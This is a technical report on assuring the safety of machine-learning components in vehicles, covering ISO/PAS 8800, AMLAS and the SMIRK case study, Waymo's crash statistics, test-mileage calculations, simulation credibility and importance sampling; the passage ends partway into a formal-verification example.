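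### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a vehicle that use AI, mainly machine learning. It also covers some parts that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), the trained network in a pedestrian detector would fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional code that resizes the camera images would stay under ISO 26262.

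The document doesn't cover hazard analysis, so developers have to use the two older standards to identify their hazards and safety requirements. ISO also limits the document to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, which excludes factory robots and would probably have excluded Uber's developmental test vehicle. The document gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, although many developers now label their training images with such tools. It also doesn't give details of particular methods, such as the deep neural networks that most perception systems use.

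### From allowed misses to a trained model

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers write safety requirements for the AI element, choose an architecture, collect data, train a model and test it, and they go back a step when the result falls short. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of these requirements, which include the vehicle-level safety requirements, the range of inputs the system must handle, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation.

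When a model cannot meet its requirements, perhaps because suitable data is too hard to find, its developers must tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle. According to Skoglund and colleagues, that team can restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or build in redundancy.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the cycle for a network that finds stop signs.

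| Step | What Hawkins specifies |
|---|---|
| Vehicle-level limit | A permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Requirements on the component | Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m; report no sign in more than 99% of frames where there is none; place signs within 1.2 m of their true position |
| Requirements on the model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage |
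| Requirements on the data | Images like those from the vehicle's camera; only UK signs; boxes that enclose the whole sign; equal numbers of each sign; every viable combination of conditions |
| Verification | Tests on separate data, prepared by people who did not develop the model |

Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. Hawkins trains many candidate models, keeps those that meet the requirements, and picks the one with the best trade-off between misses and false detections. The reasons for each choice go in a development log. The results of every step then go into the assurance argument, the explanation of why the evidence supports the original safety requirements.

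The weakest step is from the first row to the second. Hawkins gives neither the permissible number of misses nor the calculation that leads from it to 95% of frames. A detector could meet the 95% requirement and still miss one stop sign in 20 in every frame in which that sign appears. If the vehicle passed 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, it would drive through five of them. The false-detection requirement is also looser than it looks, because at ten frames a second it allows a false stop sign about every ten seconds. The decision software therefore has to combine frames before it brakes, and the safety of the result depends on how errors cluster across frames.

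The data requirements are also hard to meet. The listed conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across 43 types of sign, and Hawkins has about 52,000 images. Some combinations never occur, but many of the rest must have no image. Hawkins reports a shortage of images with heavy rain and fills it with synthetic ones. A dataset can have plenty of rainy images and plenty of dark ones but none that are both, and checking one condition at a time would miss this gap.

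For verification, Hawkins adds images that combine difficulties, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until simulated haze reaches a level of 0.5. A developer would still have to establish how much real fog that level corresponds to.

### Nine properties of the data

ISO/PAS 8800 names nine safety-related properties of data, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) turns them into checks. In the table, completeness and independence follow the paper's summary of ISO's definitions, and the other seven properties have their usual meaning in data engineering.

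| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Measured values, such as the distance to a person, are close to the true ones |
| Completeness | The data covers the whole range of inputs, including safety-critical scenes, and no required field is empty |
| Correctness | The labels are right, so a person does not appear as a post |
| Independence | No information leaks between datasets through shared sources or collection methods |
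| Integrity | Nothing has corrupted or altered the data without authorisation |
| Representativeness | The mix of cases matches what the vehicle will meet |
| Temporality | The data is recent enough for its use, and its timing is right |
| Traceability | Engineers can find where each item came from and what they did to it |
| Verifiability | Someone can check whether the data meets its requirements |

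**Independence** fails easily with video. A person who takes six seconds to cross a road appears in 60 almost identical images at ten frames a second. If an engineer shuffles the images before dividing them, the same person ends up in both the training set and the test set. Suppose that 90% of the test images have a near-copy in the training set and the detector misses 0.1% of those, while it misses 5% of people it has never seen (invented numbers). The measured miss rate is

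$$0.9\times 0.1\%+0.1\times 5\%=0.59\%$$

On the road, almost no one the detector encounters was in its training data, so the real rate is 5%, more than eight times as high. Locations can also leak between training and test sets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of models that build road maps from sensor data, in which scores dropped significantly when the two sets came from different locations.

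A dataset can fail on **temporality** even when every image is accurate and correctly labelled. Suppose a company collected its images before electric scooters became common. Its detector may label a scooter rider as a pedestrian because the rider is standing upright. The planner would then predict walking pace for someone travelling at 15 mph.

**Representativeness** fails if, for example, a company records only on weekdays between ten and two, when most children are in school. The data may still include a few children, so it could pass a completeness check. Removing unsuitable items does not always make the data representative. Hawkins starts with images of German roads and removes those showing signs that Britain does not use. But most German signs stand on the right of the road and most British ones on the left, so the remaining images may still teach the model to look in the wrong place.

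A developer may want extra examples of rare cases in the training data, but Hawkins warns against balancing the verification data in the same way. If half the people in the verification data were children, the overall miss rate would not reliably estimate the miss rate on a street where one person in ten is a child.

A written check can fail to test the property it was written for. Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. This catches a real process failure, such as annotators labelling only 9,500 of 11,000 images, but 10,000 annotated pictures of empty roads would pass. Another requirement is that pedestrians in the dataset be at most 70% hidden. A dataset in which everyone is in full view passes, and the rule excludes someone just emerging from behind a parked car, whom the vehicle most needs to notice early.

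Abbaspour and colleagues also recommend methods that could expose such gaps before anyone writes a test. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. For example, they might apply "less" to "images of partly hidden pedestrians" and ask what happens when the dataset has too few.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In 2021 the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method for the same work, with Hawkins as first author. It isn't limited to road vehicles, so robot makers can use it too. Developers who follow it produce 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence.

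| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to do | Closest part of ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the learned component must meet | Requirements on the AI system |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable performance and robustness requirements | Refined AI safety requirements |
| 3. Data management | Specify, generate and check separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Dataset life cycle |
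| 4. Model learning | Train the model and test it internally | Design and training |
| 5. Model verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on its training | Verification |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system in its ODD | Integration and validation |

Each of the last five stages ends with its own argument, and these arguments together form the safety case for the learned component. ISO/PAS 8800 covers more, with separate chapters on confidence in the software used for training and on measures during operation.

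### SMIRK, a complete example in simulation

The most detailed public application of AMLAS is to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues developed SMIRK in a driving simulator, described it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), and published the code, the data and the whole safety case. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators.

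SMIRK assists a human driver (Level 1), and its ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a straightforward rural road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor, a separate on-board check, then looks for signs that the image is unlike the training data. It compresses and rebuilds the part of the image containing the detected object, and rejects the detection if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. SMIRK brakes only if the monitor accepts the detection.

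The monitor is there because the team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something other than a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier for the driver to control.

#### Requirements and data

The team required SMIRK to detect pedestrians within 80 m in 93% of images. The distance makes sense because a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 m in four seconds. The team took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that SMIRK could achieve it. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries, so meeting it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

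All the data came from the simulator. Eight human figures each walked or ran through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which SMIRK should not brake.

The team assigned each figure to only one dataset to keep the datasets independent. The development set contained a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. The final verification set contained a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not worked on the model ran the verification.

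This separation is stricter than in many real projects, but it conflicts with the team's attempt to make the data representative. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians in the complete dataset, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden. But every image of a child is in the verification set, so the detector was trained without any. A developer has to check the mix in each set separately.

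#### Results

The table shows the results on the verification data, which contains 208,884 images.

| Requirement as written | Detector alone | With runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detect pedestrians in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Make false detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
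| Miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK did not meet all of its written requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it did. Their results table uses a limit of 3% for sequences with repeated misses, but the written requirement allows only 1%. SMIRK exceeded the 1% limit with the monitor on, and the detector failed without the monitor because of false detections. The sequence requirement is the only one of the four that covers consecutive misses, which can exhaust a miss budget.

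The results for different people show where the monitor did its damage.

| Group in the verification data, all distances | Missed by detector alone | Missed with runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Male construction worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| People partly outside the camera's view | 16% | 22% |

The child's high miss rate comes mostly from distant images. SMIRK missed him in 24% of images beyond 80 m, where a child fills only a few pixels, but in 0.6% of images within 80 m, which is well within the requirements. Borg and colleagues ran this check because they considered the child the most troublesome case.

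The results for the construction worker are more worrying for a developer. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and adding the monitor raised that to 2,600. All the extra misses happened within 50 m, where there is the least time to brake. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of the images within that range, so it would have failed the 7% requirement if the team had applied it to him alone. The overall miss rate was only 3.2% because SMIRK missed the other two figures much less often.

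The monitor probably treated the worker as an unfamiliar object because it had learned from people in casual and business clothes. SMIRK's design makes this error worse, because once the monitor rejects an object, it ignores that object in every later frame. The monitor, which is meant to prevent needless braking, could therefore keep the car from braking for a road worker. The team's log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children and partly visible people, but not this case.

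Tests of the whole system did not reveal the missed detections of the construction worker. The team selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, distance and direction, covering every pair of values. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m or 20 m from the moving car, which left too little room to stop. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes. Four scenarios with the worker are too few to rule out a failure that affects fewer than one image in ten.

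#### Limits and later work

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the study. The simulator contains only what someone puts in it, so the network had very few examples of objects other than pedestrians. Every person had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a simpler one. SMIRK is not required to recognise people sitting or lying on the road. The monitor was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects nearer than 10 m. The safety case leaves out cyberattacks. The team warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

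The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names on anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the record of who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the study.

SMIRK is a simulation study from 2022, when ISO/PAS 8800 was still in preparation. Skoglund and colleagues at RISE, the Swedish institute that took part in SMIRK, have since applied the finished document to a network that estimates the charge in an electric car's battery. They assign part of the safety work to a simple monitor of voltage and temperature, which engineers can develop under ISO 26262, and they test the network by feeding it faulty sensor values.

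In all three examples, the learned component does one narrow task, and engineers can compare its output with the truth. An end-to-end model has no separate detector to check in this way, although developers can still test whether the vehicle stops.

### Sorting AI by how far existing methods reach

Some learned components need much less new work than a pedestrian detector. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report for all industries, sorts uses of AI by two questions.

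The first is whether the AI carries out a safety function, helps engineers to develop one, affects one indirectly or has no influence on safety. ISO/PAS 8800 is meant for in-vehicle AI that has safety requirements, whether it performs the driving function or acts as a safety mechanism. SMIRK uses AI for both, since its monitor is also a neural network.

The other question is whether known methods can make the technology safe enough. The technical report has three classes:

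- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are sufficient. An example might be a small network with two inputs that replaces a table of engine settings, if engineers can compare its output with the right value at every setting.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap.
- **Class III:** nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

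A pedestrian detector is not in Class I. Assessors would put it in Class II if they think methods such as those in ISO/PAS 8800 are sufficient, and in Class III if they don't, so the classification can't settle the main dispute. The classification is more useful early in a project, when a company can still give a safety function to a simpler component. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements to what was only guidance. Robot makers have the most to gain from it because they can't rely on ISO/PAS 8800.

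The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it requires developers to justify their requirements, data, training and tests. EASA emphasises generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on data it has not seen, and evidence that the model installed in the aircraft still behaves like the one the developers trained. Its 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them, not AI that flies without human oversight. Aviation authorities set numerical limits for dangerous failures of aircraft systems, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for large aeroplanes, whereas a carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to supply its own limit.

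### Does a good process say anything about the failure rate?

Critics of process standards argue that a company can follow every required step and still not know how often its detector fails. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects more specifically that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, but that those standards provide no way to do this for Level 3 systems. Hawkins's example has the same gap, between misses per 1,000 miles and 95% of frames.

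ISO/PAS 8800 does not claim that its process guarantees a low failure rate. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and is changing too fast for one document to specify what would make the remaining risk acceptable. Each project must therefore make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, using both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. The process also requires pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component.

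That is a fair reply to the charge of false promises, but it does not answer the objection about error rates. It also departs from ISO 26262, which, as Salay and Czarnecki observed, relies on careful work rather than a measured error rate for software. That approach was easier to defend for conventional code, whose errors come from mistakes that careful people can find and remove. A trained detector can miss a pedestrian even if nobody made a mistake, so its developers have to measure how often it does.

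Process still matters because it determines whether the measurement is credible. The detector that scored 0.59% because of leaked images would have passed a test that only set a numerical limit of 1%. Only a check on how the company divided its data would have revealed that the real rate was 5%.

SMIRK supports both sides. The team followed all six stages, held formal inspections and used independent testers, but still declared success against a looser limit than the one they had written down. Yet the process also made them report results for separate groups, and they published enough detail for outsiders to find the problem with the construction worker. Outsiders could not have found such a problem if a company had released only its overall miss rate.

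An assessor also can't determine how much evidence is enough just from seeing that the process was good. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images show only three people, in 1,848 scripted scenarios. The team did not use all five of the simple shapes available, and even all five could not have represented everything else on a road.

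## Deciding how much test evidence is enough

A large set of test images, like SMIRK's, can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Miles on public roads are less likely to mislead in this way, because the vehicle meets real people about as often as it will in service. But deaths are so rare per mile that even a dangerous vehicle can drive a long way without causing one.

### How far to drive without a death

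Suppose a vehicle is involved in deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then $e^{-rn}$. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a developer has to drive so far that a vehicle with rate *r* would have had at most a 1 − *C* chance of getting there without a death:

$$e^{-rn}=1-C\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln(1-C)}{r}$$

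At 95% confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the required mileage is 3 divided by the death rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. NHTSA (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million. The projection for the first quarter of 2026 in NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) is 0.99, which gives 303 million, but a full year is a better benchmark than one winter quarter.

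These figures assume that nobody dies. After one death, the requirement at the 2025 rate rises to about 430 million miles, and after two, to about 570 million. The EU's stricter indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would require 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at an average of 30 mph.

The formula also works for robots, with hours in place of miles. If a factory set a hypothetical limit of one serious injury per million robot-hours, 100 robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years without a serious injury to support the claim that they meet it.

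Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of self-driving vehicles before release, because the fleets of 2016 would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

### Why a modest improvement takes far more miles

A vehicle that is 20% safer than human drivers would be involved in an average of about 2.4 deaths over 272 million miles. It would have only a 9% chance of finishing without one, so it would usually fail the test above. To show that the vehicle is safer, its developer would have to keep testing after deaths occur and compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

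Let *μ* be the number of deaths expected from human drivers over the same distance. The safer vehicle should have 0.8*μ*, but both numbers vary by chance, by roughly their square roots. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the improvement is real, the gap has to cover both variations:

$$0.2\,\mu = 1.645\sqrt{\mu}+0.84\sqrt{0.8\,\mu}$$

The solution is *μ* ≈ 144 deaths, the number expected in about 13 billion miles of human driving. Demonstrating a larger improvement, or an improvement in less severe outcomes, takes far fewer miles. The table shows the same calculation for the human crash rates that Waymo uses as benchmarks in its cities, except for deaths, which use the national rate.

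| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed if the true rate is half | Miles needed if the true rate is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 5 million | 38 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 12 million | 89 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 95 million | 680 million |
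| Death | 0.011 | 272 million | 1.8 billion | 13 billion |

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argued that 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but did not claim they were enough to detect differences in severe ones.

### What a software change does to the count

The formula assumes a constant death rate, but the rate can change whenever developers update the software. Suppose a fleet drives 272 million miles without a death, split evenly across ten software releases. The newest release has driven only about 27 million of those miles. Its record alone rules out only rates above about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

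Miles driven on earlier releases should count for less if the developer has since retrained the model that detects pedestrians than if it has only fixed a display, but there is no formula for how many to keep. Waymo pools miles from different releases when it compares itself with human drivers. It argues that most of the miles are recent, that splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers have long pooled data on different makers' emergency braking systems. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge the fleet's past effect on safety, but it provides weak evidence about a new release. If the newest software accounts for 10% of the miles and doubles the injury rate, the pooled rate rises by only 10%.

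Milder crashes are more frequent, so counting them shows sooner whether a new release is less safe. Waymo's vehicles are involved in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a release doubled that rate, 15 million miles would usually be enough to notice, because there would be about 20 crashes instead of the ten expected with the old software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The total reached 271.3 million by June 2026, so the whole fleet now covers 15 million miles in about four weeks, while a company with 50 vehicles would need years.

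### What the largest fleet shows

Waymo compares its driverless crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table covers all 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
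| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation on those counts, which accounts for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treats the human figures as exact.

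The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its vehicles drive most. This matters because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, explains that early automated driving in San Francisco took place in areas with fewer crashes than the county average, while the later commercial service operated where the expected crash rate was over 30% above it. All five authors work for Waymo. The newest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for its method covers 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total.

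*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, is the best outside check. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports by hand to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted airbag deployments, for example, but not complaints of pain from people who then left the scene. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. An interval that accounts only for chance would run from roughly 59% to 75%.

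IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS and Waymo chose and counted the crashes differently, so their agreement is the most persuasive part of the evidence.

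### Disputes over the comparison

Self-driving companies have to report far more minor crashes than human drivers do. Waymo therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for serious-injury crashes, but it leaves a crash out of that category if it can't obtain the police report in time. It counted only three such crashes, so three more would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%. In San Francisco, Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS finds only 35% fewer police-reportable ones. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests the lower figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

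A crash between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts every crash that involves one of its vehicles, so its crash rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make a fleet that is as safe as human drivers look 1.8 times as dangerous.

**Empty vehicles.** A robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among crashes that met a severity threshold, somebody was hurt in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles but only 28% of those involving driverless ones. Among driverless vehicles with a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. That gap is in how often a crash injures someone, not how often vehicles crash, so the 42% doesn't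 apply to Waymo's overall safety advantage. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed also fell by 82%.

Waymo's comparisons with human drivers leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo's cities also get little snow. Its benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

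The benchmark is the average human driver, in cars of all ages, which Streetsblog USA considers far too low a bar. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 92% lower than that of all human drivers and 90% lower than that of drivers of recent models. The "competent and careful" driver that regulators want as a standard is harder to use, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

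**Other fleets.** Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for these comparisons. Its record is not evidence of how safe its competitors are, because fleets can differ a lot. An early comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless vehicles than for Waymo's.

Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates in order to cover companies that don't publish mileage. In rear-end crashes above the severity threshold, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle struck them. For human drivers that ratio is 1. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that such methods suit automated vehicles, because the methods need a type of crash that the technology doesn't affect, which is hard to find when the system does all the driving. Jang also concedes that a vehicle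 that brakes abruptly could cause others to hit it and so improve its ratio. Jang's result can be checked against mileage data. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, which gives a ratio of 0.09/0.60, or 0.15. The advantage therefore looks real, at least for Waymo, whose vehicles also account for most of the driverless crashes in Jang's data.

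### What the fleet data can show about deaths

At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo has had three crashes involving serious injury or death and does not publish how many were fatal. If none were fatal, the fleet would have almost exactly the mileage needed to claim a lower rate than the national average, but if all three were, its rate would be about the same as that average. The national average also includes rural roads and freeways, which makes it a poor match for city streets. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate result on deaths.

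The large drop in serious injuries still makes a drop in deaths likely, because the two usually have the same causes, such as speed and running red lights. But this inference depends on serious crashes being fatal about as often with automated vehicles as with human drivers. Automated vehicles may have rare failures that human drivers don't, such as pulling over with an injured person underneath. A few such deaths could change the result for fatalities without much affecting the total number of injuries.

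Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. How much these results add to the evidence depends on how trustworthy the simulator is.

### Testing chosen scenarios

Most miles are uneventful and teach a developer little. Scenario-based testing skips them. Engineers list the situations that could lead to a crash, estimate how often the vehicle meets each one, and test each separately. The crash rate per mile is then

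$$r=\sum_s f_s\,q_s+r_{\text{other}}$$

where $f_s$ is how often scenario *s* occurs per mile, $q_s$ is the chance of a crash when it does, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the rate from everything missing from the list.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 1,000 miles, and the developer wants to show that the vehicle hits fewer than one in 1,000 of these pedestrians (invented numbers). By the rule of three, the developer needs 3,000 encounters without a collision. The vehicle would have to drive about 3 million miles on the road to meet that many pedestrians, but the same trials might take a few months on a test track with a dummy.

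The trials have to differ in the ways that matter, so developers measure coverage. The simplest measure divides each condition, such as walking speed or light level, into ranges and counts the share of combinations tested. Eight conditions of five ranges each give 390,625 combinations, too many to test on a track. Many teams settle for testing every pair of values, as the SMIRK team did. Pairwise coverage catches a failure that needs rain and darkness together, but it can miss one that also needs dark clothing.

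Covering every item on a list does not measure $r_{\text{other}}$. Road data can help, through the Good–Turing estimate. If a developer sorts *N* observed events into types, the chance that the next event is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by *N*. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 conflicts with pedestrians, and 40 types of conflict appear only once. About 0.4% of future conflicts will then be of a new type. If a vehicle has one conflict every 50 miles, it will have one of a new type about every 12,500 miles. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have many of these every day, though most would be harmless.

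### When to believe a simulator

Simulation makes it practical to run millions of scenarios. *TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate for the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. After about 6,000 test episodes and 936 hours of computing, the estimate was 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile (one every 240 miles), about 2,000 times the human rate.

That number leaves out perception errors, because the test gave the planner the true position of every object. The human rate in the comparison, 1.86 crashes per million miles, appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. With 3.3 as the benchmark, the ratio would be nearer 1,300. Either ratio suggests that the planner is poor, unless the simulated road users behave more dangerously than real ones or the connection between the two programs causes some of the crashes. Only a comparison with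 real driving could rule out those explanations.

A credibility assessment is meant to show how well a simulator matches reality. Under EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the assessment covers five properties of the simulator: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what skill its users need, and whether it suits the intended use. Engineers run some scenarios both on a track and in the simulator and measure the difference. If simulated stopping distances are wrong by up to 0.6 m, a vehicle that stops 0.4 m short of a pedestrian in simulation has not passed the test. It must either stop more than 0.6 m short in simulation or be tested on the track.

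A simulator's credibility also depends on what it is used to test. A simulator that reproduces braking well may still render people poorly. In SMIRK's simulator, everyone had the same radar signature, so no number of runs could have revealed a problem with detecting small children by radar. Waymo's simulator and driving software share a foundation model, which makes it especially important to compare simulations with real recordings.

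Regulators are still defining what makes a simulation credible. UNECE, the UN body that hosts the vehicle regulations, covers the subject in its *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. But according to UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing in vehicle regulations more generally still had to settle uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

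### Sampling rare events on purpose

Even a fast simulator wastes most of its runs if it copies ordinary traffic. Suppose a pedestrian steps out less than a second ahead of the vehicle in one encounter out of 100,000, and the vehicle hits half of those people and nobody else. The chance of a crash per encounter is then 5 × 10⁻⁶. A developer who sampled encounters at random would need 20 million runs to estimate that chance to within about 10%.

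Importance sampling makes the dangerous cases common and then corrects for having done so. If *f* is the real probability of an encounter *x* and *g* is its probability in the simulator, each crash counts with weight *f*/*g*:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

If half the runs are sudden steps, each of those runs has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 runs, about 500 will be sudden steps and 250 will end in crashes, so the estimate is 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is the correct crash rate. The error is about 5%, with a tiny fraction of the runs that ordinary random sampling would need.

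The method relies on *f*, which has to be estimated from data collected on real roads. If people step out suddenly ten times as often as the developer believes, the real crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. The developer also has to know which situations are dangerous. If the vehicle sometimes fails to detect people in yellow clothing who cross at a comfortable distance, 1,000 simulated runs that concentrate on sudden steps may easily include no such failure. A sensible design therefore reserves some runs for ordinary encounters.

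### Combining simulation, track and road

Each method covers a weakness in another. Simulation covers many combinations, track tests show whether the simulator has the physics right, and road tests show how often each scenario occurs and which scenarios are missing from the list. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the new UN rules, GTR No. 26 (the companion to UN Regulation No. 185), requires manufacturers to validate the system through virtual, track and real-world testing. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the framework as a whole requires the same combination and that the methods must be credible.

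Under the UN approach, the manufacturer has to convince an assessor that the combined evidence meets its acceptance criteria. The approach does not set a fixed number of runs or miles in place of the mileage formula. Combining three weak sources of evidence does not produce strong evidence if they share a gap. If the list of scenarios omits people in wheelchairs, the simulator and track tests will omit them too, and only road tests can reveal the problem.

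### Proving a property of a neural network

All these methods test samples. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region, including untested inputs.

Consider a warehouse cart whose speed depends on the distance *d* to the nearest person, in metres. A tiny network with two neurons sets the speed in metres per second:

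$$u=\max(0,d)-\max(0,d-1)$$

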